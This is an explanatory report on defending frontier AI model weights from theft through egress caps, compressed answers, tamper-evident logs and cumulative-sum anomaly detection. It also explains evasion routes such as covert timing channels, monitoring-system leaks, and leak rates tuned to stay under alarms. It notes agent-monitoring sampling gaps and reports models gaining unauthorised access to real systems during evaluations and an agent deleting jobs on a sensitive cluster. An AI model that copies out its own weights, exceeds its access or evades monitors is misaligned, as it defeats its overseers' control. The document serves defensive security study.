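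Rinberg and colleagues, in their work on verifying answers, suggest requiring every message that leaves an inference server to match a request that came in, which makes the slack harder to use. The thief then has to tamper with answers to real users or send requests from their own accounts, and both leave evidence for an investigator to find.

Demand also grows. The consultancy figures quoted earlier imply that the world's output of tokens grew by about 25 per cent a month. A site whose traffic grew that fast would take two weeks to reach a cap set 10 per cent above its current traffic. New data centres absorb some of the growth, but a successful developer will still have to raise its caps often. A thief who can't get past the cap may target the people and systems that can raise it, so they need to be protected as strongly as the weights.

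### Logs, staff, images and video

Answers to users are only part of what leaves a data centre. Engineers download logs, and researchers run large batches of test questions and analyse the results at their desks. The cap has to be higher if all of this counts towards it, but if the developer exempts some kinds of data, the thief can send the weights out disguised as one of them.

Greenblatt proposed that approved staff work in a second data centre next to the one that holds the weights. One cap would limit how much data the first centre sends to the second, and another would limit how much the second sends to the outside world. Researchers could then read logs and analyse millions of the model's answers without any of that material leaving the premises. He suggested subsidising outside customers to work there too if they used the model heavily and didn't need to take the data away. Engineers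 would still have to administer the machines remotely, but he expected this to create very little traffic.

Much of what a model writes can also stay within the inner site. Users rarely need the reasoning a model produces before it answers, and if the model drafts several answers and picks the best, only that one has to leave. The inner site would keep the rest for inspection and would need a way to retrieve the hidden reasoning when a user continued the conversation.

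Thiergart and colleagues recommend similar reductions in output, including one for AI research. The protected model would send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside the enclave would run the experiment. Their network has no connection to the public internet and serves only the developer's own staff and systems. A company that sells a chatbot cannot cut its output as far, because it has to send every customer a full answer.

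How text is sent also affects how much data leaves the server. An ordinary internet packet begins with a header, which holds at least 40 bytes of addressing and control data. A server that sends an answer one token at a time, at four bytes a token, sends eleven times as many bytes as the text contains. Putting ten tokens in each packet reduces the total to twice the text. Greenblatt suggested combining many users' answers in one message and writing a new protocol with very short labels. The US government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce also mentions taking packet headers apart and rebuilding them at the boundary, which would remove anything a thief had hidden in them.

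A cap loose enough for images, speech and video gives little protection to a language model behind it. Brown and colleagues recommend keeping the language model on separate machines, but this works only if the developer also limits traffic between those machines and the media servers. Otherwise a thief can copy the weights to the media servers and send them out from there. The image and video models remain behind the looser cap, so the developer has to protect them in other ways or accept a higher risk of theft.

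### Greenblatt's case and his later doubts

Greenblatt also hoped that a cap could protect a top model for its whole working life, because the model's total output would not be vastly larger than its weights. Suppose a model processes 20 tokens per parameter while in use, as many as it was trained on, and a tenth of them are output. It then produces two tokens per parameter, or eight bytes of plain text, which makes the total output four times the size of a 16-bit weight file. If the developer could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, the output would be only an eightieth of the size of that file.

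Greenblatt applied the idea to a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights. He imagined the model writing a book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens in all. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB. A thief who replaced all of them with stolen data would have only a tenth of the model.

He thought there was about a 25 per cent chance that such limits could ensure, fairly cheaply, that nobody stole the weights without physically breaching the data centre's security. He thought it about 60 per cent likely that serious work on compressing answers and limiting uploads would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee. He added that he was not a security expert and that he was most uncertain about the ratio of output to model size.

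Greenblatt later found the strategy somewhat less compelling, because developers had begun to release smaller models. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters, because it wrote 220 tokens a second. At 16 bits each, those parameters would take up 200 GB, which the reference servers could send out in under five hours at their normal rate. Developers were also using more computing power on each answer, which makes small models more attractive. He thought the change mattered less than it seemed, since most of that extra computing produces reasoning that users don't have to see.

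As of 2026, the largest models have grown again, but even the highest estimate for frontier weights in the previous section, 19 TB, is well short of 100 TB. Output has grown much faster than Greenblatt imagined. Google's models together produce an estimated 43 TB a day, as calculated earlier, which amounts to his 800 trillion tokens every 75 days. A lifetime guarantee therefore looks unachievable for a model that serves the mass market. It remains plausible for a very large model that a company keeps for its own research, which is the main case the SL5 draft is meant to cover.

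### Compressing the answers

A developer can lower the cap without turning users away if the same answers take up fewer bytes. Text compresses well because a language model can predict much of it. Arithmetic coding uses these predictions to shorten the file, storing a token to which the model gave probability *p* in −log₂ *p* bits. A token takes one bit if the model gave it a probability of 50 per cent, about 0.015 bits at 99 per cent, and about ten bits at one in a thousand. Uncompressed text uses about 32 bits per token, however predictable it is.

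Greenblatt described how to use this. The strong model runs in an inner data centre, while a weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate, runs both there and in an outer data centre that deals with users. The outer site passes in a question, and the strong model writes the answer. The inner site then uses the weak model's predictions to encode each token of the answer. The outer site uses its identical copy of the weak model to decode the answer and sends the text to the user. Fabien Roger tested the principle for him with small models trained to imitate larger ones and got below one bit per token. Greenblatt doubted that the method would get below 0.1 bits per token unless the developer also trained the strong model to write more predictably.

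In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested compression on real chatbot conversations. Two of the five authors, Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr, work at Anthropic. The team used Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the predictor, which reduced the text to 18% of its original size. They then sorted the conversations into ten topics and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each. With the right adapter, the text shrank to 9% of its original size on average. Programming and technical conversations improved most, from 28% to 10%.

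In practice the system has to choose an adapter. When it chose from the user's question alone, it picked the right one only 55 per cent of the time, but the text still shrank to 0.10 of its original size because even a wrong adapter averaged 0.13. Results on a second collection of conversations were similar, at 0.17 without adapters and 0.10 with them.

These ratios depend on how one measures the size of the original text. Rinberg and colleagues compared the compressed text with about 15 bits per token, the minimum needed to pick a token from Mistral's vocabulary if all tokens were equally likely. Rinberg's estimate of 1 TB a day assumed 16 bits per token, so the ratios convert almost directly into days for the reference case. A developer whose 1 TB is ordinary text at 32 bits per token would gain about twice as much from compression.

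Chatbot users usually need a good answer rather than exact wording, so the team asked the strong model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible while keeping enough information to infer the correct result. On competition mathematics problems, arithmetic coding alone compressed the original answers to 7.3% of their size. Rewriting them first reduced this to 3.9%, and choosing the most compressible of ten rewrites reduced it to 3.4%. The rewrites were about four times shorter, but rewriting only roughly halved the compressed size because the model had removed stock phrases, which are the easiest to predict and so already compressed well.

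The table shows the least time a theft would take under each method in the reference case. These times assume a cap with no slack and a thief who takes over the whole line. The last row, for the question-and-answer method described below, applies only if that method works every time.

| How answers leave | Share of original size | Daily cap | Full 1 TB file | 72 GB copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 | 1 TB | 1 day | 1.7 hours |
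| Arithmetic coding | 0.18 | 180 GB | 5.6 days | 10 hours |
| Arithmetic coding with adapters | 0.09 | 90 GB | 11 days | 19 hours |
| Brief rewrite, then arithmetic coding | 0.034 | 34 GB | 29 days | 2.1 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.004 to 0.0006 | 4 to 0.6 GB | 250 to 1,667 days | 18 to 120 days |

The essay on text compression gives 20 days for rewriting, by doubling a starting figure of ten. That may be more accurate for ordinary conversations than an estimate based on the 0.034 figure, which comes from mathematics answers that were easier to compress to begin with. If rewriting also halved the 0.09 that adapters achieve on chats, the theft would take 22 days under the cap, but the team left that combination for future work.

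Arithmetic coding with adapters is the closest to practical use, since users get exactly the text the model wrote. Its one serious technical weakness is that the two copies of the weak model must calculate identical probabilities, but different chips, or even different groupings of requests on the same chip, produce slightly different numbers. One mismatch can turn the rest of an answer into nonsense. Rinberg and colleagues list partial remedies, such as matched hardware and software at both ends, extra bits that correct small differences, and restarting the code at intervals so that an error spoils only one block. They still call the problem open. The developer also has to pay to run a 7-billion-parameter model twice for every answer.

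Rewriting is technically easy, and a developer could introduce it now, but it changes the answers users receive. The shortest text that lets a reader infer the result won't serve a student who wants to see each step of a proof. The team found that choosing compressible answers didn't reduce accuracy, but did not test whether those answers were clear or useful for teaching.

Compression also makes it harder for a monitor to tell stolen weights from text, because both look like random bits when well compressed. If a thief sent random-looking bits through the channel, the outer site would decode them into fluent text, because the decoder turns any string of bits into words to which the weak model assigns high probability. The developer therefore still needs to check that the strong model produced an answer, even if the answer is fluent.

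### Ten yes-or-no answers

The most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. Rinberg and colleagues used Haiku and Opus, the smallest and largest of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. Haiku attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, such as whether a particular step is right. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Only the ten answers have to leave the inner data centre, because a second copy of Haiku inside it can generate the same questions. Opus's full responses averaged between 164 and 1,083 tokens depending on the test, so the ten answers, at one bit each, are between 0.06% and 0.4% of the size of a full response.

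The problems were ones that Haiku had failed and a stronger Claude model had solved. After the ten questions, Haiku got 23 to 72 per cent of them right on the easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones.

Those rates overstate how much Opus helped. When Haiku answered its own questions in a control experiment, it recovered 19 to 67 per cent of problems on the easier tests and 6.5 to 36 per cent on the harder ones. Opus's help added at most about nine percentage points, on geometry, and Haiku did slightly better without it on two of the eight tests. The figure of 72 per cent comes from only 12 problems in number theory, of which Haiku alone recovered 67 per cent. Opus could also see the correct answers when it replied, which it couldn't in real use. Most of the benefit came from making Haiku check its work, and a copy of Haiku in the outer data centre can do that without any data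 leaving the inner one.

The transcripts show why the method often fails. Haiku sometimes asked Opus about every step of a solution that was wrong from the start, and Opus confirmed each one. On programming problems, Haiku asked about details such as type hints and missed the bug. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains. The format also doesn't suit some kinds of knowledge. For example, a small model that can't work out the square root of 17 won't find it by asking whether its approach is right.

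Rinberg says the method is not ready for production, and estimates that in the reference case it would stretch the theft to 250 days if it worked every time. The theft would take much less time if the method worked only sometimes. Suppose 72 per cent of all answers left as ten bits and the system sent the rest with adapters at 0.09. The failures would then make up nearly all the traffic, the average would be about 0.026, and a thief would need 39 days for the full file. Stretching the theft to hundreds of days requires a method that almost never has to send a full answer.

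### What developers have put in place

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold the company's weights. Most of the more than 100 new security controls followed established practice elsewhere, but Anthropic described this one as more unusual and experimental. The company expected "over time" to reach limits low enough that an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected, but it did not claim to have reached them in May 2025. It has given no figures for its limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it would take to copy the weights out.

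Before engineers could limit outgoing traffic, they had to find out what was leaving and why, which Anthropic said had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Its security systems can also block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. The company called the bandwidth caps a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that becomes necessary.

Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls as work still to do, but did not say whether any of them affected the egress limits. If any did, a thief who found one could get around the cap.

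A cap's security also depends on who controls the network. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, argues that weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies that host them. If a cloud company runs the switches that enforce a cap, its staff, or an intruder with their access, may be able to raise the cap. A limit built into hardware the developer controls, as the SL5 draft requires, would remove much of that risk.

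Security chiefs from other developers have helped plan stricter caps. Thiergart and colleagues thank Dane Stuckey of OpenAI and Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, for contributing to the draft that calls for hardware caps, but note that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

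## What has to be recorded for a theft to be visible

An egress cap gives the defender time, but a thief who uses only the spare capacity under the cap disrupts no users and sets off no alarm. Staff can find such a theft only in records of what people and machines did. They have to decide in advance which records to keep, because they can't reconstruct a file read later if no machine logged it.

### Traces at each stage

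| Stage | What to record | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the weights | Logins, approvals, refused requests | A thief using a valid account for a plausible reason |
| Reading the files | Account, file, amount and time of each read | Copies from a server's memory or a disk snapshot |
| Decrypting them | Each release of a key, and to which machine | Later uses of the same key |
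| Running the thief's code | Every program start, with its account | Code inserted into a program that is already running |
| Compressing and staging | Processor load, new large files, transfers between machines | Work in small pieces, with no staging file |
| Sending data out | Addresses, times and bytes for each connection | Data hidden in permitted answers or their timing |
| Carrying data out | Drive serial numbers, disconnections, door and camera records | A drive that someone copies and puts back |

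Inference servers read the weights from storage when they start up and then keep them in memory, often for weeks. If each of the 10,000 servers in the earlier example restarts once a month, the storage system delivers the full 1 TB about 333 times a day, and one stolen copy adds 0.3 per cent to that day's total. Nobody would notice that on a graph of read volume. Staff can find the stolen copy by checking every read against the record of server starts, because the thief's read won't match any of them.

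A thief who already controls an inference server can copy the weights from memory, which leaves nothing in a log of file reads. A snapshot, which copies a whole disk block by block, doesn't appear in that log either, so the developer has to log snapshots and backups separately.

If the developer encrypts the weight files, a separate key service has to release a key before a machine can use them. The service's log of these releases is useful because an intruder would have to break into another system to change it. But a machine may be able to read the files any number of times after one release, and a server running the model already has the decrypted weights.

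An inference server normally runs the same few programs for weeks, so a new command shell or compression tool stands out. Extra processor load is weaker evidence, since load also varies with demand. An unexplained 72 GB file, the size of the smallest usable copy estimated earlier, would be much stronger evidence.

### Flow records and content inspection

A flow record summarises one network connection. It holds the two addresses, the start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes, but none of the data transferred. Routers need little processing to produce these records, and many reduce it further by examining only a sample of packets, such as one in a thousand, and estimating the totals from that sample.

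Sampling works well for bulk transfers. The 72 GB copy fills about 48 million full-size packets, and the router would sample about 48,000 of them. A 1 MB transfer fills fewer than 700, and about half the time the router would sample none of them. A thief who splits the copy into 72,000 of these transfers adds just as much to the total outflow, but no single connection looks large.

Content inspection means reading the data itself, for instance to check that a message contains text in the expected format. Encryption hides the content from anyone without the key, though the addresses, times and volume stay visible. To inspect encrypted traffic, the developer needs a gateway that decrypts it, reads it and encrypts it again. That gateway handles every customer's conversations in readable form, which makes it a target too.

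A thief can encrypt the stolen data before it reaches the gateway, so that removing the outer layer of encryption exposes only random-looking bits. Those bits are suspicious if the developer permits only plain text, but they look normal if it permits compressed traffic. If the thief has hidden the weights in fluent answers, neither the flow record nor a format check will reveal them, and the defender has to re-run the model to look for them.

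Flow records are also less useful when the thief and the developer rent storage from the same cloud company. Thousands of customers share the storage service's addresses, so in those records a copy sent to the thief's account looks like a backup to the developer's own. The cloud company's storage log can distinguish the accounts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) also describes a rule that prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's perimeter.

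### Logs an intruder cannot rewrite

An intruder with administrator rights on a server can edit the logs stored there. The server therefore has to send each entry immediately to another machine, which should keep an append-only log, meaning that new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed or deleted. The people who administer this log need different accounts from the people who run the servers, or one stolen password will give an intruder access to both.

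To expose tampering, each log entry can include a hash of the previous entry. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. An intruder who took over the log machine could still recalculate every hash. But if the developer copies the latest hash to an unconnected system each minute, the intruder can't rewrite anything older than a minute without causing a mismatch.

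Hashes don't help if the server sends false entries, so the defender needs a second record from equipment the intruder doesn't control. If a server's log shows 100 MB sent and the network switch it is plugged into counted 10 GB, staff know to investigate. Numbering the entries reveals whether any are missing, and a regular signal from each server lets the log machine raise an alarm if the signal stops.

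Logs can also fail without an attacker. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to the blogger's account in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic handled about 133 million exchanges with data-labelling contractors while its filters for biological weapons were not blocking anything. The setting that turned the filters off also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, so for eleven months nothing from this traffic reached reviewers. Anthropic could search the traffic later only because it had kept transcripts. Apart from deliberate tests, a new filter flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no concerning misuse in them.

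### Matching answers with requests

Almost everything an inference server sends should be an answer to a request, so the defender can try to account for every outgoing byte. At four bytes per token, the reference case's 1 TB a day is 250 billion tokens. If the average answer has 500 tokens, the servers send 500 million answers a day. A 200-byte log entry has room for the request ID, the account, the time, the answer's length and hash, and the sampling seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices). A day's entries would take up 100 GB.

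The defender adds up the sizes of the logged answers, allows for packet headers and repeated packets, and subtracts the result from the bytes counted at the boundary. A thief can hide stolen data in the unexplained traffic that remains. If the log misses 1 per cent of answers, about 10 GB a day is unexplained, enough to steal the 72 GB copy in about a week or the full file in 100 days. If it misses 0.1 per cent, stealing the copy takes 72 days and stealing the full file takes nearly three years. A thief who receives the data through their own accounts leaves no unexplained bytes, but the log lists those accounts.

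The developer has to keep these records for longer than a slow theft takes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company is moving towards keeping data on the use of its most capable models for 30 days, partly because some attacks become visible only across many requests. The change affects customers whose agreements had exempted them from data retention. Thirty days would cover less than a sixth of the 188-day theft that Brown and colleagues calculated. A developer could keep the short entries for much longer without the conversations, since a year of entries fills only 37 TB. But checking an answer by re-running it requires the original request, so the developer has to do this before deleting the text.

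### Drives, timing and the monitoring system itself

Network records don't show someone carrying a drive out of the building. Suppose each of the 10,000 servers has eight drives and one drive in a hundred fails each year. Technicians then remove about two failed drives a day, and a thief can pass off a theft as another repair. The developer has to record each drive's serial number when technicians remove it and again when staff destroy it, and compare both records with the server's log of the disconnection. If someone copies a drive and puts the original back, the inventory is still correct, so the only traces may be a short interruption on the server and the camera footage. Encrypting the drives makes such a copy useless without the key.

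A thief can also hide data in the timing of ordinary answers, for example by delaying a packet slightly to signal a 1 and sending it at once to signal a 0. This doesn't change the text or the byte count, and flow records don't include the gaps between packets. If the servers send every token in its own packet and each packet carries one hidden bit, the reference traffic could carry 31 GB a day. The thief would have to record packets on the developer's outgoing line to collect all of it. A thief who receives 0.02 per cent of the answers through ordinary accounts would get 6 MB a day and need more than 30 years for even the 72 GB copy. Sending packets at fixed intervals would remove the hidden signal but slightly delay answers for users.

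A thief could also send weights out through the monitoring system. If each of the 10,000 servers sends 1 kilobyte of measurements a second to a dashboard, that adds up to 864 GB a day, nearly as much as all the text sent to users. Many companies use dashboards run by outside vendors, and a thief could hide pieces of the weights in error messages or made-up readings. Crash reports are riskier because they can include a copy of a program's memory, which for an inference program contains the weights. A developer can avoid most of this risk by keeping detailed logs inside the protected site and letting out only short summaries, in a fixed format and under the same egress cap as everything else.

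### Machines that belong to someone else

A developer that rents machines depends on the cloud provider for part of the record. The provider can supply flow records and storage logs, but its staff run the switches, the disks and the hypervisor (the software that divides a physical computer among customers). Someone who controls the hypervisor may be able to copy a rented server's memory without leaving a trace in the customer's logs, although chips that encrypt memory make this harder.

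Anthropic serves its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also develop AI models. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that, because of this arrangement, Anthropic could not keep its promise to stop corporate spies unless its providers were secure against their own people.

Much of the dispute depends on who counts as an insider. In May 2025 Anthropic changed its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats it promised to stop, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). The February report defines them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. A cloud administrator could fit that description, but the policy treats cloud providers as third parties and requires Anthropic to document how models on their machines meet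 the same standard. On that reading, Anthropic's promise still covers a corporate spy at a provider.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, replied to the essay that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. His reply answers the charge that Anthropic holds its providers to a lower standard, but it doesn't let outsiders check the protections. It also doesn't refute the essay's technical point, because Anthropic needs the provider's help to see what happens beneath the software it rents.

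### What Anthropic discloses about its monitoring

The February report lists ten notable controls on weight security. One is central monitoring, in which Anthropic collects logs from across its infrastructure and searches them automatically for anomalies. Other controls produce records an investigator could use. For instance, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, and anyone using a privileged cloud account has to log in again every hour. The list doesn't include figures for how much the logs cover, how long Anthropic keeps them or how quickly an analyst sees an alert.

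In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) placed weight security under "blocking interventions", separately from its description of how the company monitors AI agents. The blogger found the same ten controls in the appendix. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six, so readers can't tell whether central monitoring is one of them.

Anthropic described the monitoring of weights in more detail in October 2024, when it published non-binding plans to store its main security logs centrally and automatically detect access to critical assets across all of them. It also planned to install fake model weights as decoys. No legitimate job needs to open a fake file, so even one read would be strong evidence of an intruder. The ten controls from 2026 don't include decoys, but a company that uses decoys has good reason not to disclose them.

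More recent changes at Anthropic may have made theft easier to see. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in April. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and expanded its monitoring of individual machines. Blocking by default helps detection because engineers have to list every permitted route, and each refused connection can be logged.

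Anthropic publishes much more about how it monitors its own AI agents, which matters here because a model might try to copy out its own weights, or an intruder might take control of an agent that has useful access. Other AI models review samples of the agents' traffic afterwards. The table gives the sampling rates from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The last column shows how many requests give the monitor a 50 per cent chance of seeing at least one, assuming it picks requests independently and at random.

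| Internal traffic | Share sampled | Requests for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning outputs from common agent tools | 100% | 1 |
| Reasoning outputs with signs of tool use | 5% | 14 |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% | 3 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 347 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 3,466 |

Even a capable monitor can't detect an attack if it never receives a record of it. In the February report, an earlier version of the monitor flagged 91 per cent of 187 simulated subtle attacks, but every test gave it the transcript. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March trying to get around the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

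Traffic outside the sample may still be in a log that investigators can search later. But in the August report's episode mentioned earlier, there was no monitoring record at all of the agent activity that deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no record to confirm this.

In another case the records existed, but no one had examined them closely enough. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It began the review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic admitted that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The office of US Representative Casar asked the company whether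 it could now affirm that there were no other incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi cited the late discovery as a reason to doubt Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would catch a model behaving badly, and was not convinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out of its systems.

Anthropic also learned of the contractors' stolen access to Mythos Preview from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. None of these cases involved stolen weights. The logs around the weights may be better than those around evaluations and contractors, but the published descriptions are too general to tell.

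### Following one authorised copy through the logs

A developer can test its log coverage by tracing a copy it already knows about. Suppose engineers move the reference model to a new cluster, and one person writes down every step as it happens. A second team, which knows only the date, then tries to reconstruct the transfer from the central log, including who asked for it, who approved it, which machines received a key and where the new copy is now. The byte counts should also agree. The storage system should have logged 1 TB of reads, the switches about 1.03 TB including packet headers, and the new cluster 1 TB of writes.

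Each step that the second team can't find is a gap in the records. The team should also measure how long entries take to reach the central log. If they arrive an hour late, a thief using the whole reference outflow will have sent more than half of the 72 GB copy before anyone can see the first entry. The team should check that the machines' clocks agree too, because a difference of a few minutes can lead an investigator to match a read with the wrong approval.

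An ordinary transfer tests only the route engineers normally use, and a thief would probably choose another. The developer can repeat the exercise with a dummy file of the same size by restoring it from a backup, copying it through a disk snapshot, sending it in small pieces over a week, or having a technician carry it to another building on a drive. Hiding one log from the second team in each trial would show which routes the team can detect only with that log.

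Systems change constantly, so last year's test results may no longer apply to the network. Anthropic's February report describes automatic tests of new infrastructure code that check, for example, that two machines cannot exchange traffic if they are not supposed to. A developer could test its logs in a similar way by sending a small marked file along every permitted route each day and alerting staff if an expected log entry is missing.

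## Spotting unusual transfers and access

Logs help only if someone can pick out the theft among millions of ordinary entries. Most detectors compare current activity with a baseline of normal activity and flag anything that departs too far from it. To build a baseline for traffic, engineers collect several weeks of flow records and work out how much data each machine sends at each hour of the week, where the data goes, and how much these patterns vary. An access baseline records which accounts open which files, from which machines and how often.

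The method assumes that no theft took place while the engineers were collecting the records. If a thief was already sending out 20 GB a day, the baseline includes the leak and the detector will treat it as normal. Engineers therefore need to measure each regular transfer and identify the job that produces it.

### Why inference servers are easier to baseline

An inference server does one job, so its normal traffic is predictable. It receives requests from a few known machines and sends answers back to them, loads weights from storage at start-up, and sends log entries to the log machine. Engineers can write down most of this baseline from the system's design before measuring any traffic. Normal traffic is much harder to define for office computers because people browse the web, join video calls, install software and send large attachments to new clients.

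One simple rule is to raise an alert whenever a machine contacts an address for the first time. If each of the 10,000 reference servers does this innocently once a year, staff get about 27 alerts a day, and many will share a cause such as a software update. In an office where 2,000 employees each open ten new websites a day, the same rule produces 20,000 alerts a day, which is too many to read.

Unusual transfers are harder to spot on research clusters than on inference servers, because researchers start new kinds of jobs every week and move checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) that can be terabytes in size. A 1 TB transfer would be very unusual on an inference server but may be routine on a research cluster, which is another reason to keep finished weights off research machines.

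### Fixed thresholds and cumulative sums

The simplest volume alarm is a fixed threshold. Suppose the reference site sends an average of 1,000 GB a day, and the daily totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 GB. If staff will accept one false alarm per 1,000 days, they can set the threshold at about 1,155 GB. A thief who adds 50 GB a day will set off the alarm only on an unusually busy day, which takes 55 days on average. Stealing the full 1 TB takes only 20 days, so the thief will usually finish before the alarm goes off.

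A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which the statistician E. S. Page devised in the 1950s, also counts excesses too small to cross a threshold. To look for a leak of 50 GB a day, the defender subtracts 1,025 GB (the average plus half the leak) from each day's outflow and adds the result to a running total. The total can't fall below zero, so quiet weeks don't offset a later theft. An alarm level of about 250 GB again gives one false alarm per 1,000 days.

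Suppose the site sends 1,080, 1,060, 1,110, 1,070 and 1,090 GB on five successive days. None of these reaches the fixed threshold, but the running total climbs to 55, 90, 175, 220 and then 285 GB, so the alarm goes off on the fifth day. The test takes about ten days on average to detect a steady leak of 50 GB a day.

According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, he showed in 1971 that when false alarms are rare, essentially no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay. He also found a formula for the delay, which can be used to estimate how much a thief can take before the alarm.

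### How much a thief can take before the alarm

Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the daily outflow, *r* the amount the thief adds each day, and *γ* the average number of days between false alarms. For each day's outflow, CUSUM calculates how much likelier that figure would be with a leak than without one, and adds up the logarithms of these ratios. With bell-shaped noise, a leak makes the sum rise by an average of *r*²/2*σ*² a day. An alarm level of about ln *γ* keeps false alarms to one in *γ* days, so the sum takes roughly 2*σ*² ln *γ* / *r*² days to reach it. The thief takes *r* on each of those days, which gives

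*loss before the alarm ≈ 2σ² ln γ / r*

With *σ* = 50 GB and *γ* = 1,000 days, the loss before the alarm is about 34,500/*r* GB. At 100 GB a day, the thief would take about 345 GB before the alarm. Below about 35 GB a day, the thief would have the full 1 TB before the alarm.

This is only an illustration, because no developer has published how much its outflow varies. It assumes that each day's noise is independent of the day before, that the average stays constant, that the thief adds the same amount every day, and that the defender has tuned the test to that amount. Real traffic breaks all these assumptions. For example, a product launch can raise outflow for a whole week, so the defender needs a higher alarm level to avoid false alarms, and a thief can take more data before triggering it.

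The formula is also too pessimistic about slow leaks, because Lorden derived it for a leak of fixed size and a very large *γ*. For a leak of 5 GB a day it predicts a delay of 1,382 days, although a false alarm would come after 1,000 days on average even with no theft. A more accurate calculation uses two equations for noise that builds up continuously, which also work well for daily totals:

*γ = (2σ²/r²)(e^h − h − 1)* and *delay = (2σ²/r²)(h − 1 + e^−h)*

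The defender finds the alarm level *h* from the first equation and uses it in the second. The table compares the results in the reference case, with one false alarm per 1,000 days for every method.

| Leak per day | Days to take 1 TB | Days to alarm: fixed threshold | CUSUM, short formula | CUSUM, fuller formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 10 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 50 GB | 20 | 55 | 14 | 10 |
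| 35 GB | 29 | 119 | 28 | 19 |
| 20 GB | 50 | 280 | 86 | 43 |
| 14 GB | 71 | 404 | 176 | 72 |
| 5 GB | 200 | 717 | 1,382 | 243 |

By the fuller formula, the thief can take at most about 14 GB a day to get the whole file before an alarm would, on average, go off. With the fixed threshold, the limit is 86 GB a day. The egress cap described earlier left 100 GB of slack a day, enough to take the full file in ten days. A thief who also has to avoid a CUSUM alarm would need about 71 days.

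Volume monitoring does not protect the 72 GB copy, the smallest usable one estimated earlier. At every rate in the table, the thief has on average taken more than 300 GB by the time the alarm goes off. Sending all 72 GB in one day would raise that day's outflow by less than one and a half standard deviations, and a rise of that size happens by chance about once a fortnight.

A thief who knows the detector's settings can adjust the rate of the leak to them. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) studied an attacker who knows *γ* and makes the leak smaller as *γ* grows, in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*. They found conditions under which the detection delay grows in proportion to *γ* rather than to its logarithm. The alarm for a real theft then comes little sooner than a false alarm would, so staff have no reason to think it is real.

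Below a certain rate, a thief who slows down further takes less on average before an alarm. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) shows that the attacker does the most damage with a leak rate proportional to 1/√*γ*. At that rate, about 5 GB a day in the reference case, the thief takes an average of 1.2 TB before the alarm. Under about 2 GB a day, the average loss falls below 1 TB again, because even a false alarm would probably come before the thief had finished.

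The defender can therefore lose much less data by accepting more false alarms. Allowing one a month instead of one every 1,000 days cuts the largest average loss from 1.2 TB to about 210 GB. But staff have to investigate every alarm properly, and they may become less careful after dismissing many false alarms in a row.

The defender also has to guess how fast data is leaking. A test tuned to 50 GB a day takes about 207 days to detect a leak of 10 GB a day, while one tuned to 10 GB a day takes 111. Running several tests tuned to different rates covers a wider range, but each one adds false alarms.

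### What finer baselines gain

The largest average loss before an alarm is proportional to *σ*, so the defender can best improve the test by removing variation they can explain. Comparing Mondays with Mondays removes the weekly pattern. Growth is harder to correct for. At the 25 per cent a month estimated earlier, normal outflow rises by about 7.5 GB each day, and a CUSUM test with a fixed baseline would raise a false alarm within about eleven days. A baseline that follows recent traffic avoids this, but it also adjusts to a leak that starts small and grows slowly.

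Engineers can avoid both problems by running the test only on traffic that the log of answers doesn't account for, which grows much less than the total outflow. If this traffic varies by 5 GB a day instead of 50, the largest average loss falls from 1.2 TB to about 120 GB. If it varies by 1 GB, the largest average loss is about 24 GB, small enough to protect even the 72 GB copy. The test still misses data hidden inside logged answers.

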